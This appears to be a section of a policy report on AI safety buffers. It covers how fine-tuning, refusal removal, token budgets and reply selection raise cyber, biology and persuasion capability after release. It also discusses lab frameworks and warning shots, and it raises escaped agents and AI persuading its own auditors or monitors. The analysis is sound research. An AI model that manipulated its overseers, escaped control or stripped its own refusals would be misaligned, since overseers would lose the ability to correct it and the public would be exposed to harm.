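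Access to the best tools is also limited. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that only "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for essential services such as local governments and community banks. Admitting more people raises the chance of admitting an attacker, and one participant told Fernholz that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. The participant also thought that OpenAI had recently made the tool worse at finding flaws. Defenders with a restricted model may face attackers using an open model with its restrictions removed.

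### Biology: slow to build, but useful against many threats

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, whereas every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and administered. AI might shorten the design stage, but design was already quick in 2020, and most of the eleven months it took to develop a Covid-19 vaccine went on trials and production. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

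The better defences in biology work before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. Toner, in what she calls a non-expert's sketch, lists stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Masks work even if the virus hasn't been identified, so stockpiling them raises the closing threshold for both natural and engineered outbreaks. But a stockpile takes money and years of upkeep, with no visible result until an outbreak happens.

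Screening DNA orders could be quicker, because it mostly requires software and rules. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed that August without a replacement, for administrative rather than scientific reasons. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun, because models were close enough to helping novices make known pathogens. If she was right, the delay used up part of it.

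Screening also has gaps that rules in one country can't close, since a buyer can go to a foreign supplier or, eventually, make short pieces of DNA on a benchtop machine.

### Persuasion: little sign that the quick measures work

Platforms can label AI-written messages within weeks, but labels may not make the messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message made no significant difference to that shift, although most of them believed the label. The experiment tested honest labels on single policy messages, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a labelled fake video or a long relationship with a chatbot.

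Bernardi and colleagues suggest that platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a person, attach records of where an image came from, and let users add corrections. These measures act on public posts and wouldn't reach private conversations. A propagandist can also leave the record off an image or hire real people to open accounts.

Public scepticism is harder to judge. People who learn that AI can fake a recording may believe fewer fakes, but they may also believe fewer genuine recordings. Bernardi and colleagues cite research on this "liar's dividend", which lets politicians dismiss real evidence as fake. Defence should therefore be measured by whether people get better at telling true from false, rather than by a general fall in trust. That improvement probably requires education and trustworthy institutions, which take longer than seven months to build.

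Remedies are also slow. Malawi held a new election after evidence emerged of tampering with paper results, which investigators could examine. It would be much harder to prove that chatbot conversations had changed enough votes to alter a result.

### Autonomous operation: fast measures and no head start

The quickest defences apply to AI systems that people still control. A developer can switch on a monitor, close a network connection or stop a test within hours. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI already had monitors but was slow to use them.

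But the buffer gives defenders no extra time against loss of control. It works for misuse because attackers get an ability after defenders do, whereas a model could act against its operators before anyone outside the company has access to it. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger, and she is less hopeful that people can adapt to it as they go.

Toner thinks export controls on chips could realistically limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but not who puts eight chips in a basement. Such controls might therefore slow the arrival of more capable systems, but they would do much less to stop an escaped copy of a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

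An escaped agent would also need computers to run on, and unless it rented them, it would probably break into poorly protected ones. Patching those computers leaves fewer for it to use, so some cyber defence work also raises the closing threshold for autonomy.

### Whether cyber favours defenders in the end

There is a good argument that AI will eventually make software safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled software flaws in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, once they find nearly every flaw an attacker could find.

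A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. The table shows how many of the flaws found by attackers are still open.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 95% | 5 | 50 |

In this example, better AI first raises the number of open flaws that attackers know. That number later falls if defenders fix everything they find, but it never falls if they fix half or less. Open-source maintainers have so far fixed about an eighth of what Anthropic has reported to them, though that share may rise, since many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws too minor to matter. Five open flaws may also be as useful to an attacker as fifty, if one is enough to get in.

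Lohn and Jackson (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, using other mathematical models. They found that automated attack-writing helps attackers more than automated patch-writing helps defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either.

Defenders have lasting advantages. They can search code before they release it, which an outside attacker usually can't, and they can make a repair once and send it to every user. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far safer in the long run for this reason, but warns that the period when flaws are found quickly and patched slowly brings new risks. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term, because existing patching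 routines weren't designed for this volume of fixes.

The closing threshold could even fall during that period, because every published patch that people fail to install gives weaker models a flaw they can exploit without discovering it themselves. A backlog of such flaws would shorten the warning interval even if no new model came out. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress had changed the risk for all organisations.

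Several fields could also need the same resources at once. Toner thinks adaptation might fail if new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a danger of losing control of AI all arrived within a few years. A government that could manage either a wave of cyberattacks or an engineered outbreak might not have enough officials, engineers and public patience to manage both.

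## How much models gain after release through tools and further training

Defenders usually prepare for the model the developer tested, but attackers may end up with a more capable one. They can give the same model more time, more attempts or new tools without changing its parameters. If they have the weights, they can also train it further. A model that was safely below a threshold at release could therefore cross it months later without any announcement of a new model.

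If ability doubles at a steady rate, the effect on the warning interval is easy to calculate:

**warning lost = doubling time × log₂(gain)**

Suppose a model is two doublings below the closing threshold and ability doubles every four months. People would expect to have eight months left. If somebody then writes software that quadruples the model's ability, the model reaches the threshold immediately.

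### Gains measured as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains. They estimated how much more computing power developers would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the computing power, adding the browser is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computing power.

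Most of the reviewed improvements helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computing power, and some helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training used an estimated $50 million of computing power, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

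If developers doubled their training compute every six months (an invented rate), a factor of five would equal 14 months of progress and a factor of 20 would equal 26. This equivalence holds only for the tasks in question, because a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results, and researchers may prefer to report the tests that make their methods look good. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test, so any other improvement looks large by comparison.

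Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so the easiest gains of 2023 may no longer be available. But Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from such improvements. Work from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both points. Better agent software seems to add little to recent models, while extra computing power adds more than it used to.

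### Cyberattack: longer runs and more attempts

Most tests stop a model after it has used a set number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised this limit on its short hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, without changing the models. The best models' time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours to about 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated earlier.

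The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. AISI also found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. A factor of seven would then equal eight months of progress instead of 13. Either way, a government that relied on tests at the lower limit would greatly overestimate how much time it had.

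Few attackers would find the longer runs too expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, the average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. About 8% of the tasks required more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so there was no obvious stopping point. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

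Even a limit of 50 million tokens is now too low for the hardest tests. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. That limit would have made at least half of its successful runs fail.

Attackers can also improve a weaker model cheaply. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, within a limit of eight hours of computing on a single advanced chip, which cost less than $36. The model initially solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The best method let the model revise its own instructions after each failure, which raised its score to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The researchers gave it no outside help or expert knowledge.

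Hacking suits this kind of improvement because success is easy to check, so a model can stop when it succeeds and repeat the approach that worked. But the gains from a small budget depend on being able to start again. An attacker can examine a copied program thousands of times, while a live network may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. The attacker then has to practise elsewhere and succeed in one attempt, and Wei and colleagues found much smaller gains from a small budget in that situation. Part of the 40% also comes from comparing several attempts with one.

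### Biology: refusals, browsing and missing data

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how capable further training could make it in biology and cyber. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

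The biology version improved substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version improved only slightly on professional-level puzzles, by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every version scored zero without hints, as did o3, the OpenAI model Wallace and colleagues used for comparison.

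Most of the biological improvement came from ending the refusals and from using a web browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and more practice at hacking didn't correct them.

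Much of the gain in biology was therefore existing ability that the model's refusals had hidden. This makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters a great deal for testing. If a developer records refusals as low scores, the model's scores will jump when somebody removes the refusals, even if the model has learned nothing.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged even the modified versions to be below High in both fields. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also concede that their training data was limited and their scaffolding simple. On the other hand, they note that assembling some of the biological data took more expertise than a novice would have, so a novice might benefit only if someone more skilled shared a modified model.

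Extra computing power seems to help less in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times on a multiple-choice test of practical biological knowledge and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added an average of only 0.3 points across six models on a test of medical conversations. Medicine is only a rough stand-in for weapons work, but the gains are probably small in both for the same reason. According to AISI, extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, and a model can't determine whether a culture will grow by reasoning alone.

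Specialised biological models work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data so that it would be of little use for designing them. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that cheap further training restored part of the missing ability. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version's predictions of the effects of mutations in human viruses had a correlation of 0.16 with laboratory measurements, up from 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is still weak, but closer to the score of a model whose developers had left nothing out. The model recovered much less of the ability for viruses more distantly related to those in the new training data.

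The study didn't test who could use the restored ability. A sequence or a score is of little use to someone who can't interpret it or test it in a laboratory. Gains in specialised models therefore probably shorten the warning interval for skilled groups well before they help novices.

### Autonomous operation: little gain from better agent software

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that commercial coding tools produce much longer time horizons than the simple, general-purpose scaffolding METR usually uses to test models, though some people had suspected they would. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, almost exactly a tie. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

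Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens for each attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. When METR gave 32 million tokens to Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the horizon barely changed. One reason may be that people normally use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

METR was replacing one good scaffold with another, so this doesn't show that scaffolding is useless. Starting points also explain much of the apparent conflict with AISI's hacking results. AISI found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* started from the largest budgets that testers already use, and found a gain of 1.3 percentage points on one software test between 7.3 and 10 million tokens,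 and 0.3 points on another between 16 and 30 million. Most of the gain in software had come at smaller budgets, and METR began its comparison at 8 million tokens.

METR could also have missed a moderate gain. Its estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which is more than two doublings. When METR re-measured 14 models with new tasks and testing software in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the results generally fell within the earlier ranges, but that is less reassuring when the ranges are so wide. Software tasks also don't show whether better tools would help an escaped model earn money or copy itself.

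### No reliable ranking of the domains

Wallace and colleagues' study is the only one of these that modified the same model for two dangers, and the model gained more in biology. AISI's work on token limits suggests the opposite, with large gains in hacking and almost none in medicine. The two results are compatible because Wallace and colleagues mainly measured the effect of further training and removing refusals, while AISI measured the effect of extra computing power when the model is used.

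Results also differ among the hacking studies. One found a large improvement on a budget of $36, while OpenAI found almost no improvement on a seven-figure budget. But the $36 study's baseline was an older model making a single attempt at easy puzzles, whereas OpenAI's was a model already extensively trained as an agent and allowed 12 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI also ran its tests before November 2025, when AISI and Irregular first saw models make good use of much larger budgets.

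Longer time horizons, higher test scores and better correlations can't be converted to a common scale, and Davidson and colleagues' training-compute measure hasn't been applied to the newer results. None of these studies tested persuasion. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that extra computing power matters most in cyber and refusals hide the most ability in biology.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

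Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, with developers applying safeguards at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. The buffer should be at least as large as the gain users could add later. The next table shows the buffer implied by the measured gains, using AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 months for autonomy. AISI derived the autonomy figure from METR's data.

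| Domain and test | Gain to allow for | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, tested with 2.5 million tokens | 7 times | 2.8 doublings, or 13 months |
| Cyber, tested with 50 million tokens | Unknown, since scores were still rising | Unknown |
| Autonomy, tested with a good scaffold | 2 times, as a precaution | 1 doubling, or about 4 months |
| Biology, tested with refusals in place | From zero to above the experts on one test | No meaningful figure |

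For example, if a 40-hour horizon in hacking were dangerous (an invented threshold), a developer that tested with 2.5 million tokens would need to act when the measured horizon reached 5.7 hours. The allowance for autonomy is a judgement. METR found no significant gain, but its researcher thought a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might do better, though probably by no more than a factor of two.

In biology, setting the margin as a multiple of the model's score doesn't work when that score is zero. The developer has to test a version that doesn't refuse and has the tools an attacker would have, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would still have to set the remaining margin separately for each test, in points, with very little evidence about how many are enough.

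The margin also depends on how long the model will remain in use. A developer that hosts its model can retest it and withdraw a risky tool, so the margin has to last only until the next assessment. It should still cover the developer's own further training, because a later version of Claude Mythos Preview did markedly better than the one AISI first tested. METR allowed for this in its GPT-5 report by judging whether further incremental development of similar models was likely to be dangerous. An open-weight model needs a larger margin because nobody can recall it. UK AISI and CAISI stopped Kimi K3 after 100 million tokens, but people who download the weights can let it continue for as long as they can pay.

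The drawback of a 13-month margin is that it restricts models more than a year before they become dangerous. In cyber, testing with larger token budgets would make much of that margin unnecessary. At AISI's average of $10 per run, a thousand runs at 50 million tokens would cost about $10,000, which is very little compared with the cost of delaying a model by a year.

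## How AI persuasion could weaken the response to other warnings

A safety margin gives people time, but the time is useful only if they decide to act. Somebody has to take the alert seriously, officials have to judge that the danger is real, and the public has to accept the burdens of the response. While cyberattacks and pathogens can harm the people who make these decisions, persuasion can change what they decide, even about dangers that have nothing to do with persuasion.

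Suppose the warning interval is 12 months for cyberattack and 30 months for biology, and that noticing and responding takes 10 months in either field (all invented numbers). That leaves 2 months to spare in cyber and 20 in biology. If a persuasion campaign casts doubt on the warnings and delays both responses by 3 months, the cyber response arrives a month late, while the biology response still has 17 months to spare. Persuasion therefore does the most damage where the warning interval is already shortest.

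Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that worse public reasoning would slow the response to other problems, but he had little data on how persuasive AI could be. Much better data now exists, although most of it comes from experiments with paid participants.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

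The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

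The expert debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with people.

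AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over these debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6).

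The limit also cut the number of factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. That doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the limit changed length, speed and content together. However, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding their partner was.

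This kind of persuasion could work well against a warning. The evidence after an AI incident is often technical and incomplete, as it was after the Hugging Face break-in, and a model can offer reasons to doubt it faster than a reader can check them. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

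The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap is better established, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote or accepting an expensive law.

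### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) found that other factors can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size. If persuasiveness depended mainly on size, only a few companies could supply the most persuasive models, and defenders could watch those companies. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues.

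| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

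The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the training a developer does after the original run. OpenAI's changes to one model therefore increased its persuasiveness more than using a hundred times as much computing power would be expected to. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, never added more than one point.

Anyone with an open-weight model can make it more persuasive after release by having it write several replies and picking the best. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model chose the best. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

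On the trend for open models, a 2.3-point gain is equivalent to using nearly 20 times as much computing power for training, at the upper end of what Davidson and colleagues found for many other improvements. The buffer between leading models and widely available ones may therefore be short in persuasion. A would-be propagandist's main obstacle is probably data, since few people have tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how much each one changed someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their 2026 transcripts partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

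More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

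The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and a different training method made models about five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. Someone honestly explaining a real danger might therefore be as persuasive as someone denying it, as long as both had access to good models.

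### From paid conversations to public decisions

Most of AI's persuasive effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

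Because the persuasive effect fades, a campaign to block a new safety law would have to reach people shortly before the decision or reach them repeatedly. This is only partly reassuring, because responses to warnings often involve decisions with a known date, such as a vote in parliament, which a campaign could plan around. It is still unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

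The other difficulty is finding an audience:

**shift in average public opinion = effect per conversation × share of people who have the conversation**

If a conversation with a campaign's chatbot moved opinion by 12.9 points, as AI did among the volunteers, and 2% of the public had one, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point. If 40% of the public had the same conversation with an assistant they already used, it would move by about 5 points. Both shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone responds as the volunteers did. Short posts reach more people but persuade less. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

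Hundreds of millions of people use popular chatbots every week, and some discuss politics with them, so the companies that run these chatbots have an audience that most campaigns lack. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That influence would matter particularly after an AI incident, because developers would have a commercial interest in how governments responded.

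There is much less evidence from real campaigns. The 2026 paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but use alone doesn't show that anybody changed their vote. It also cites a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences. Unlike an experiment, which recruits its participants, a campaign has to compete for people's attention. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's analysis of 59 experiments on political advertising found small effects regardless of the message or sender.

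These averages also may not apply to opinions about AI. AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten proposals in the 2026 experiments. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told a model to manipulate people's choices about things like investments and dietary supplements. The model was least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another.

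One result does suggest that warnings about AI could be vulnerable. AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the proposal, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among the better informed, and few people know much about a new hacking test or laboratory trial on the day the results come out. But many people might distrust a chatbot that told them AI was safe. The experiments don't settle this, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and the labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested were attached to ordinary policy messages.

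AI persuasion may not need to reach the public to weaken the response to a warning. OpenAI let its hacking test continue in June 2026 on the advice of its on-call staff, which shows how few people a response can depend on. Hackenburg and colleagues list an AI system influencing its own auditors as a possible danger.

Their experiments are only indirect evidence for that danger. The participants were online volunteers talking with strangers, while a minister or a safety manager can consult colleagues they have known for years. AI's advantage may not hold against people its audience already trusts. But an employee who works with the same model every day may come to trust it too, and an experiment with a single 14-minute conversation can't test that.

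### Using AI to correct false beliefs

The same abilities could help people understand a warning. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that talking with AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. After an attack, a model could answer the particular doubts of thousands of people at once, which no government press office could do.

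But Costello and colleagues also found in 2026 that models can effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Together, the two papers suggest that the direction of persuasion depends mostly on what the model's operator wants. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, so widespread access to AI wouldn't automatically make the public better at judging warnings.

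Corrections may also come late, because a false story can start as soon as an incident becomes public, while an accurate account may have to wait for an investigation. For about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, even an honest model couldn't have explained the earlier warning signs, because OpenAI hadn't yet published them.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and Google started

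OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months in 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced in April that the company would change how it deals with persuasion, relying instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws and technical standards for recording where images and other content came from.

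A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought the decision reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a less clearly defined danger than help with a biological weapon. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected strongly, pointing out that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion on its list of research topics.

The later experiments weaken part of OpenAI's case. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is measurable and people couldn't already cause it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Researchers can now measure persuasion fairly precisely, and no human persuader in the 2026 experiments matched AI's average. But they haven't shown how a 13-point shift could lead to thousands of deaths, and an effect that mostly fades within a year is hard to call irreversible.

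Persuasion could matter to OpenAI's framework even if it doesn't cause severe harm directly. Its research list is partly for abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine safeguards against the tracked dangers. A model that could talk its monitors out of stopping a dangerous test would fit that description. OpenAI covers some of this under other names, since its research topics include deception and autonomous attacks that use social engineering (tricking people into helping).

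Google announced its new threshold in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Flynn and colleagues say the threshold builds on Google's research into how AI manipulates people. Google therefore seems to have considered the danger serious enough to track while the methods for measuring it were still developing.

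The companies agree about manipulation more than their lists suggest. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than other harms. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, including one for weapons and one for misalignment, but none for manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets severity levels for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, which the company prefers to monitor for after release.

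That monitoring would miss a campaign run on an open-weight model. Google's approach has a different weakness. Google does not recommend more costly security, partly on the grounds that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. But those defences depend on people recognising the manipulation and agreeing to act, and a successful campaign would make both harder.

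## Whether a warning in one field brings safeguards in others

A government that believes a warning may still act only on the danger that prompted it. Suppose, for illustration, that the time to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks runs out two years before the time to prepare for biological ones. The cyber warnings would help with biology only if someone responded with a safeguard that works for both. Patching a browser wouldn't help stop a pathogen, but protecting a model's weights from theft might, because a thief could use the model for either kind of attack.

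### What a warning needs in order to work

In August 2026 researchers at MIRI set out eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about effective action against superintelligence:

- The event is likely to happen at all.
- It comes early enough for people to act on it.
- It is visceral, so it makes an impression.
- It is sudden, because people get used to harm that builds slowly.
- It is unexpected enough to make people reconsider what they believe.
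- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really the cause.
- It turns people against further AI development.
- A well-formed policy is ready, and its advocates are in a position to push for it.

Meeting all eight conditions is hard. If an event had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of meeting each one independently, it would meet all eight about 17% of the time. With five such events, the chance that at least one met all eight would be about 60%. That is probably too high, because events can fail for the same reason. For example, if no policy is ready, all five fail.

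The researchers graded several kinds of event on every condition except the last, which depends little on the event. The table summarises their reasons.

| Event | Why it might work as a warning | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; could overwhelm governments; AI would help with the response |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Largely secret and gradual; armies like the results |
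| Armed robots used on people | Frightening to watch | Gradual; people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Much better drone software | A sudden jump could alarm defence officials | Would probably attract more investment |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Visceral if services fail; AI's part is fairly easy to detect | People are used to cyberattacks; defenders turn to AI |

The military examples are the least likely to provoke a backlash. An estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which uses AI in choosing targets, and the researchers think its gradual spread has made it less shocking. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, so people who see the robots may want more of them.

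The impression an infrastructure attack makes depends more on how it disrupts daily life than on how sophisticated it is. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security community remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's control systems, but drivers in the south-eastern United States ran short of fuel and began panic buying.

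The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments shouldn't wait for one.

### The case for preparing a response

Some forum writers who expect clumsy early attempts by AI systems are more hopeful, because they think planning could determine whether the response to an ambiguous warning goes well or badly. A government could decide now which test results would trigger which restrictions, before it is frightened or under pressure from a particular company. In the calculation above, raising the chance that a policy is ready from 20% to 80% would raise the chance of a successful warning from 4% to 17%.

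Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to prepare. Their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or contagious, and after the pandemic many couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. Even so, such research was still continuing in August 2025 with few restrictions worldwide.

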